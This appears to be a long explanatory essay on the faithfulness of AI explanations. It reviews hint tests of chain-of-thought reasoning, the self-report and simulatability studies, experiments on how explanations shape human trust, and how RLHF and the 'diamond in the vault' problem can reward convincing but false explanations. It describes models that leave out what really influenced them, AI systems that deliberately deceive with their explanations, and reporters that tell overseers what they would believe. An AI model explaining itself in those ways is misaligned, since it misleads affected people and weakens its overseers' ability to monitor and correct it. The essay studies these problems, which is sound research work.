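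Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion weights acknowledged the hint in 56 and 81 per cent of cases.

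The rate also depended on the hint and on the grader. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other was a program that accepted any reasoning with telltale words such as "professor" and passed the rest to a panel of three models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each grader found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It omits a sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options.

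| Hint | Claude as grader | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone without permission found this in the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

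The graders disagreed most about the cases in which a professor favoured an answer. The models probably almost always mentioned this, and then in nearly half the cases argued for the answer as though they had reached it independently. A loan officer does something similar if he remarks on an applicant's spelling and then attributes the refusal to her credit score.

The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 mentions hints depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's researchers found a rate of 39 per cent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different cues and found 59 per cent, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Young found 74.8 per cent for R1. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his grader was more generous, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Such rates are therefore a reasonable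 way to compare models within one experiment, but not a measure of the share of a model's explanations that are true.

How often models report an influence also depends on what kind it is. In Young's experiment, models were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to acknowledge social pressure. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Models may leave out an influence most often when it looks innocent. If so, a model might not report the influence of a few grammatical errors in Li Wei's case, because they look much more innocent than a stolen answer key.

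An applicant may also never see the chain of thought. Young found telltale words in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Some companies release only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may remove doubts and corrections that would warn a reader, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A bank that wants to know why its model refused someone should therefore keep the original reasoning.

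In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply to Barez and colleagues that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's calculation is spread across many parts, and any account of it in words has to leave most of it out. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and for some models more than half did. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation for answering.

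The distinction is sound, and an incomplete explanation can still be useful. But hint tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint leaves out what made the difference. Gemma's statement that Li Wei's credit score was too low might be true, and the score might have been the largest factor, but the statement would still leave out the one thing she could have fixed in an afternoon.

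### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Barez and colleagues also note that a model may write one set of steps and reach its answer by another. In one case they cite, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.

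Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by deleting or altering steps. Suppose a model writes that √144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. If it still answers 12 after someone deletes that step, the answer did not depend on it. Barez and colleagues think this happens because a model can reach the same result by several routes at once. It may have memorised the fact while also calculating it and recognising a similar problem from its training data. If one route fails, another can still produce the answer. A chain of thought describes at most one of these routes.

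The result is less damning than it sounds. Someone who knows √144 by heart might give the same justification, and it would be a good one even though she never did the multiplication. Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when it cannot solve the problem without them. A loan application with a handful of figures probably doesn't require them, so Gemma may have been able to reach its verdict on Li Wei without written reasoning. Models can solve a growing number of problems this way. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

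Barez and colleagues say that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without checking it against the model's behaviour or internals. Despite their paper's title, they do not dismiss chains of thought. Many researchers do treat them as sufficient explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

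Li and colleagues tried a check of this kind on the reasoning of a DeepSeek model looking for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its internal numbers that accompanied written statements identifying a flaw, and removed the pattern while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random pattern. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something that affected the verdict.

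Three OpenAI models also judged the reasoning, given the code and the correct answer. As a jury, they gave the right grade 42 per cent of the time, and would have reached 53 per cent by marking everything correct. In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program overrun its memory. The jury accepted this, but a human expert saw that it was impossible. A faithful chain of thought may still be no use to a reader who can't tell whether the reasoning is any good.

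### Reasons that a model gives afterwards

There is less reason to expect accuracy from self-explanations than from chains of thought, because the model writes self-explanations after it has made its decision. Barez and colleagues recount the best-known failure, in which Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Some features added something near 36 to something near 60, much like looking up an answer in a table, while others did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the one.

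The model's description is a valid justification of the answer, and a pupil could use it to check the sum, but it is a false account of how the model got the answer. The model seems to have given the explanation that people usually give for sums, which must appear many times in its training data. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behavior in the same way, by citing a plausible cause. If so, a model's explanations, like people's, will be right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one.

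To test whether a model can do better than that, researchers need a decision whose real causes are known but hard to guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such decisions by training preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o. They invented 100 characters, with names such as Macbeth and Thor, and gave each a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o on 50 of each character's choices without showing it the weights.

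The researchers used thousands of new choices to calculate the weights the trained model was using, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people. In separate conversations, where the model could not see those choices, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54. An untrained GPT-4o, which could only guess what Macbeth might want, reached 0.10, so the trained model was not relying on common sense.

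Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model to report the true weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74. For 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not planted, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights before this training (0.54² ≈ 0.29) and about 55 per cent after it (0.74² ≈ 0.55).

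Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with a figure of about 0.80 for people, from Morris and colleagues. The comparison is loose for several reasons:

- Morris and colleagues' own averages ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes, so the trained model did better than people choosing films and worse than people choosing homes.
- They worked out a correlation for each person and averaged the results. Plunkett and colleagues put all 500 weights into one calculation, which also gives a model credit for knowing that one character cares more about everything than another does.
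- People had just made 100 choices and could remember them, while the model had none of its choices in view.
- Nobody had trained the people to report their weights. The fairer comparison may be with the model's 0.46 or 0.54.

Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the model was introspecting. Training it to make the choices Macbeth would make may also have taught it to describe his tastes without inspecting its own workings. The difference hardly matters to a bank as long as the reports are accurate, but it would matter if the bank wanted to rely on reports about influences that nobody had thought to test, since a learned description is least likely to cover those.

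### Predicting the next decision

Planted preferences have known answers, but a bank's model makes ordinary decisions whose causes nobody knows. The most developed way of scoring explanations in such cases comes from Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

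1. A model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another real case that differs in only one or two respects, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model predicts how the first will judge the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The first model judges the new case, and the researchers check the two predictions.

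Chen and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023. According to Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, they found that people thought models' explanations very convincing, but that convincing explanations did not make the models any more predictable. One difficulty was that observers might predict well from general knowledge without using the explanation at all. Mayne and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the score that the observer gets without the explanation. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

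NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer correctly predicts 80 of 100 decisions without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30 per cent of the observer's errors. The same six-point gain from a starting accuracy of 60 per cent would give an NSG of only 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

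Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. The reduction was largest for predictions of diabetes, at 43 per cent on average, and smallest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, at 6 per cent. People are also better at explaining decisions with explicit criteria than matters of taste.

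A model could get a positive score without any special knowledge of itself, since an outsider might write equally helpful explanations. Mayne and colleagues made the comparison Nisbett and Wilson would have asked for, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

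| Model family | Explained by itself | Explained by another model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were slightly better than an outsider's. An outsider who knew only the case and the answer could provide about nine-tenths of their value. Some of the models' advantage may come from access to their own chain of thought, although the Gemma models, which do not write a separate chain of thought, had a small advantage too. Morris and colleagues' participants beat their observers by a wider margin, even though those observers had watched all 100 choices. The two studies use different measures, so the difference between their margins may be smaller than it looks.

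Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, though, were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. The rate was highest for very small models, and was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.2 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the model that refused Li Wei. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were covering up prejudice. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the main factors. That is reassuring about the average case, but it does not clear Gemma, because none of the seven datasets recorded how well anybody wrote.

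Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used NSG to score chains of thought from three smaller models. In the pairs where the small difference changed the model's decision, which are the cases that matter most to Li Wei, reading the chain of thought made the observers' predictions 2 or 3 points less accurate. A chain of thought gives reasons for the decision it leads to, so a reader probably expects the decision to survive a small change. An explanation that is a good guide to a model's general habits can therefore be a poor guide to what would have reversed a particular refusal, which is the information that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested companies might give.

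Lewis-Lim and colleagues also show that NSG depends heavily on how consistently a model makes decisions. One of their models, Olmo 3, originally judged whether patients had diabetes almost entirely by their glucose level. Its reasoning reflected this, and its NSG on the task was 76.7 per cent. After training to write shorter reasoning, the model classified about half of the patients with moderately raised glucose as diabetic, along with a quarter of those with normal levels. It still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its NSG fell to 11.8 per cent. No explanation of one decision could have let an observer predict the next one. Shorter reasoning did not always lower NSG, and one method cut the length of another model's reasoning by 65 per cent while slightly raising its NSG.

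### What the scores leave out

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this problem, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicted each model's most common answer. This ceiling was 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9, and 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6. Randomness therefore accounts for about a seventh of Gemma's shortfall from a perfect score and a third of Qwen's. The rest is due to the explanations or to the observers who read them.

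A deeper limit of NSG is that an explanation can predict a model's answers very well while misdescribing how the model calculates them. Someone who believed Claude's false account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58, and to almost any similar sum. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a written step is faithful only if the model's internals encode it and it contributes to the answer. An engineer who wants to know how a model will fail on unusual inputs needs an explanation that meets the stricter definition, although Li Wei could manage with one that predicts the model's behaviour.

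Researchers have no independent record of a model's real reasons to check these measures against. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats an explanation as correct if it names the word found to drive the model's verdict, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early." This works for single words but less well for a combination of factors such as income, debts and tone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that different measures can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness and that nobody has settled how to validate them.

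Developers' own reports have the same problem. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
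- It may need to write something in order to think, although the words do not reflect the calculation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and seeing whether performance suffers.
- It may carry information in its exact choice of words that an ordinary reader would miss. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the model do worse, the wording was doing hidden work.

None of the three companies publishes results for all of these. Anthropic publishes scores from an automated audit, which found some unfaithful reasoning in every model but less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful in some situations than that of a previous-generation model. Google DeepMind has published research on the subject but does not regularly include such results in its safety reports. The companies also measure faithfulness differently,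 so customers cannot use their figures to decide whose model explains itself best.

Li Wei's bank would learn more by testing the model it uses. It could take pairs of real applications that differ in one or two respects, including the quality of the English, and measure how much the model's stated reasons help someone predict its decisions. The reasons might eliminate a third of the prediction errors when two applicants differ in their finances, but none when they differ only in their grammar. The bank could then pass on the model's stated reasons about income and debt, but it would have to test for the influence of grammar directly.

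## How explanations change people's trust

Even if the bank has done this testing and knows which of Gemma's stated reasons are accurate, it still has to consider how those reasons affect the people who read them. Li Wei must decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. If the bank employs a loan officer who can overrule Gemma, the officer must decide when to do so. An explanation may make either of them trust Gemma more, but that is an improvement only if the trust is warranted, meaning that Gemma's trustworthiness causes it.

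### How much explanations raise trust

Researchers have often measured whether explanations increase trust, which is easier than measuring whether they make it better founded. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of systems that do not generate text. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was about 0.2, so explainability accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.2² = 0.04). Judging by their estimate of how much results varied between studies, the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another.

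Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews or observation. These methods record how much people trust a system, not whether it deserves their trust. If a clear explanation persuaded people to trust a bad system, this would strengthen the correlation. But a good explanation of a bad system ought to make people trust it less. If researchers tested equal numbers of good and bad systems, and every explanation worked perfectly, the average correlation might well be zero.

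### Why people ask less of human decision-makers

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm that rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was a trade secret, so he could not find out how it had reached its rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges don't usually explain how they assess defendants either, yet people seem less worried by this. They suspected that people only think they understand how judges decide.

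To test this, they borrowed a method from research on everyday knowledge. People often believe they know how a mechanical device works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. In three experiments with about 400 participants each, people rated how well they understood a decision-maker's method, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The decision-maker was a human for some participants and an algorithm doing the same job for others. About half of all participants had to explain the method in writing before giving their rating.

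| Decision | Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant's video interview was | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| What disease a scan shows | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

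People who had not tried to explain anything thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, by 1.39 points. Among those who had tried, the gap was 0.19. For recruiters, the gap among those who had tried was 0.80, less than half the gap among those who had not.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people guess how others decide by imagining how they would decide themselves, and that they do this less with algorithms, which are less like them. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are bad at it. When participants then tried to explain the judge's method, their ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. What they had been told made no reliable difference to how well they thought they understood the algorithm. On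 this account, Li Wei feels she understands the officer because she can imagine herself refusing a stranger with a score of 584, but she won't imagine the weather influencing that decision.

The experiments measured confidence rather than knowledge. Someone who can't describe how a judge assesses risk might still predict the judge's decisions quite well, and Hill relied on that kind of familiarity in defending a stricter standard for machines. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test predictions, but their results raise problems for both the equal-opacity argument and its opponents. The results suggest that people demand more of machines partly because of an illusion about humans, which is a weak reason for a double standard. But if the same illusion supports people's trust in officials, that trust is a poor model for trust in machines.

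Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors. Across five experiments with 2,699 participants, people believed they understood doctors' decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Brief interventions that made people feel they understood the algorithm also made them more willing to use it. The method also worked in a field test of Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer. This is good for patients if the app is better than the alternative, but an advertiser could use the same method to promote a bad app.

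An explanation may affect people even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could look up an explanation of it. They attribute this effect to a feeling of empowerment, and found that it can lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect depended on what the explanation was about and whether people thought it would help them use the algorithm.

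This matters for laws and policies that offer explanations on request. A link in the bank's app labelled "How we decide" might reassure Li Wei even if she never opened it and the page behind it were useless. The right to ask is still valuable because an auditor or a campaigner may open the page on her behalf. But if few applicants ask for explanations, a lender cannot treat that as evidence that they have good reasons to be satisfied.

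### Right advice and wrong advice

A better test of trust is to give people advice that is sometimes wrong and see whether they follow the right advice and reject the rest. Early experiments of this kind seemed to favour explanations, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that the AI in them was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and about 75 per cent with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even a worthless explanation.

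Bansal and colleagues chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants. One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence reached 89 per cent. Accuracy was no better, at 88 per cent, when they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was similar for logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In a third task, on book reviews, explanations did help people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

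Language models' explanations are much more fluent than highlighted words, but the early results were similar. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims and found that they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot gave the right answer half the time. An explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent when the chatbot was right, and lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. Participants rated the quality of the chatbot's justifications at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

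Whether such explanations improve accuracy overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. If that share is *a*, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

11.0*a* − 4.6(1 − *a*)

This is positive whenever *a* is above about 0.29, so on these figures explanations would help with almost any chatbot worth using. With a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would raise people's accuracy from about 63 to 72 per cent, if people responded to it in the same way. But someone who simply copied every answer would score 90 per cent. The explanations raise accuracy mostly by making people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, which is dangerous when the person is there to catch mistakes.

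The experiment most like lending had a less encouraging result. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 people tables of facts about individuals and asked them to predict, for example, whether someone earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70 per cent of the time. For some participants it also wrote an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made people reliably more or less accurate. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and across the explanation groups, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

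*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly increased the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

A loan officer may also know something that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers and showed them ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers added a rating of the candidate's personality and told participants that the AI could not see it. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendation, and more than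 81 per cent when they also saw its reasoning. Knowing the personality rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points when they saw a long version of it. The loss is modest, but participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's and knew what information it lacked, which may have kept the loss small.

### Explanations meant to deceive

In these experiments, the wrong explanations were mostly honest attempts to support a mistaken answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate deception. Its 1,192 American participants rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then received feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason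 that the researchers had prompted GPT-3 to write. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong.

Wrong labels misled people, and misleading reasons clearly made this worse, though the labels had the larger effect. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a misleading reason added another 0.32. The label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and the reason lowered it by another 0.72.

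Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison. The difference is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little room to raise her rating when an honest system agrees with her, but plenty of room to lower it when a deceptive one disagrees.

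People's own abilities gave them little protection. Participants who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less susceptible. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a misleading reason. People were less convinced by reasons for a false headline that would not support the conclusion even if true, but a competent deceiver would avoid giving such reasons.

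The figures above are for the news headlines. The trivia items deserve some caution, because the researchers counted as true a statement that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation correctly stated.

### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only if it helps her check the answer. For example, if an AI says that there is a way through a maze, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She does not need to know how the AI found the route, so it hardly matters here whether the explanation is faithful. However, this check can confirm the answer but not refute it, because a faulty route does not prove that there is no way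 through.

Fok and Weld looked at 29 earlier results to see whether people working with an AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In 21 they did not. In the other eight they did, but in three of those they also did so without explanations. The remaining five were the only results in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. The pattern is striking, but they made that judgement knowing how each experiment had turned out.

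For explanations to help, checking the AI's advice also has to be worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that most earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. It showed that explanations can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, even without an added step that forces them to think.

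This may be why the same kind of explanation can fail on one task and succeed on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

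Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people law school logic questions, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, and people who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5 per cent. Those who saw explanations were better both at following right answers and at correcting wrong ones. A reader can check a written argument against the passage it is about, which is harder to do with a verbal description of shapes. But each group had only 20 people, and even with explanations they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

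Li Wei and the officer can each check part of an explanation. If the bank tells her that it refused the loan because her debts take up 40 per cent of her income, she can see that the true figure is 13.3 per cent and complain. The officer can confirm that her score is 584. Neither can check whether someone with that score is unlikely to repay. They also can't check what the explanation leaves out, so neither would notice the influence of her grammar.

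Signs of unreliability can also help people reject wrong answers, if they notice them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When explanations contradicted themselves like this, participants' accuracy was 30.3 per cent, against 16.7 per cent when wrong explanations were consistent. When the chatbot was wrong, links to sources without an explanation raised accuracy from 21.8 to 31.8 per cent, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

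Another remedy is to argue both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge an AI's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants, and half of the AI's answers were right. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw the model's chain of thought, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table compares the results with those of Kim and Cohen and their colleagues. For the logic questions, correcting wrong advice meant finding the right answer, whereas in the other experiments people only had to reject the wrong one.

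| Experiment | Explanation | Right advice followed, without → with (%) | Wrong advice corrected, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Argument for the answer | 67.2 → 78.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Argument for the answer | 60.4 → 74.0 | 45.8 → 42.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Chain of thought | 60.4 → 75.0 | 45.8 → 46.0 |
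| Palod and colleagues, exam problems | Arguments for and against | 60.4 → 67.7 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | Argument for the answer | 62.5 → 89.2 | 27.5 → 47.5 |

Every kind of explanation led people to follow more of the right advice. Only two-sided arguments and explanations of logic questions were clearly associated with better correction of wrong advice. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not quite support this, because people who read the chain of thought judged the same share of answers correctly overall, 60.4 per cent. Each group also had only 25 people, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had already highlighted the evidence for both of the AI's leading answers and found no significant improvement.

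Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5 per cent of the AI's own chains of thought. So a lender that chose its explanations by asking applicants which ones they found helpful might choose those least connected to its decisions.

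## How a system can learn to give convincing but false explanations

Like a lender that asks applicants which explanations they find helpful, developers train language models on people's ratings. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, often with reasons.
2. People rate the answers or say which one they prefer.
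3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer.
4. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely.

None of these steps compares the reasons with the calculation that produced the answer. When raters can check a reason, they will mark it down if it is false, so training favours accuracy, but otherwise they can judge only how plausible it is, and training favours whatever sounds right. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model isn't trying to deceive people.

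### A hundred refusals

Suppose a bank wants to train Gemma to explain its refusals and collects 100 refused applications. The bank has resubmitted 60 of them with various details changed, so the raters know what caused each of those refusals. For the other 40, the raters see only the application and the explanation. Poor grammar caused ten of the refusals, six in the tested group and four in the untested group. The credit score caused the rest.

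Suppose a faithful version of Gemma always names the factor that decided the outcome, while a convincing version names whatever factor a rater would believe after seeing the same evidence. Raters who have test results believe the true factor, so both versions explain the 60 tested refusals identically. In the untested group, the convincing version always cites the credit score, while the faithful version cites grammar four times. Raters accept only one of those four explanations because they doubt that a bank would refuse anyone over spelling.

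| | Faithful version | Convincing version |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations the raters accept, 60 tested refusals | 60 | 60 |
| Explanations the raters accept, 40 untested refusals | 37 | 40 |
| True explanations, all 100 refusals | 100 | 96 |

Training on all the ratings favours the convincing version over the faithful one by 100 to 97. The bank could discard the 40 ratings it can't rely on, but then the versions tie at 60. If the raters also misread two of the test results in a way a model could learn to predict, the convincing version would repeat their mistakes and still score 60, while the faithful version would score 58.

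### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same problem in far more capable systems. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

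To predict that misleading picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, although its output shows nothing wrong. This is latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into words. The "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever that person would be right. But if the camera still shows a diamond that a thief has taken, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator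 answers that it is there.

An obvious response is to collect harder training cases. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of doing so and find a way for each to fail:

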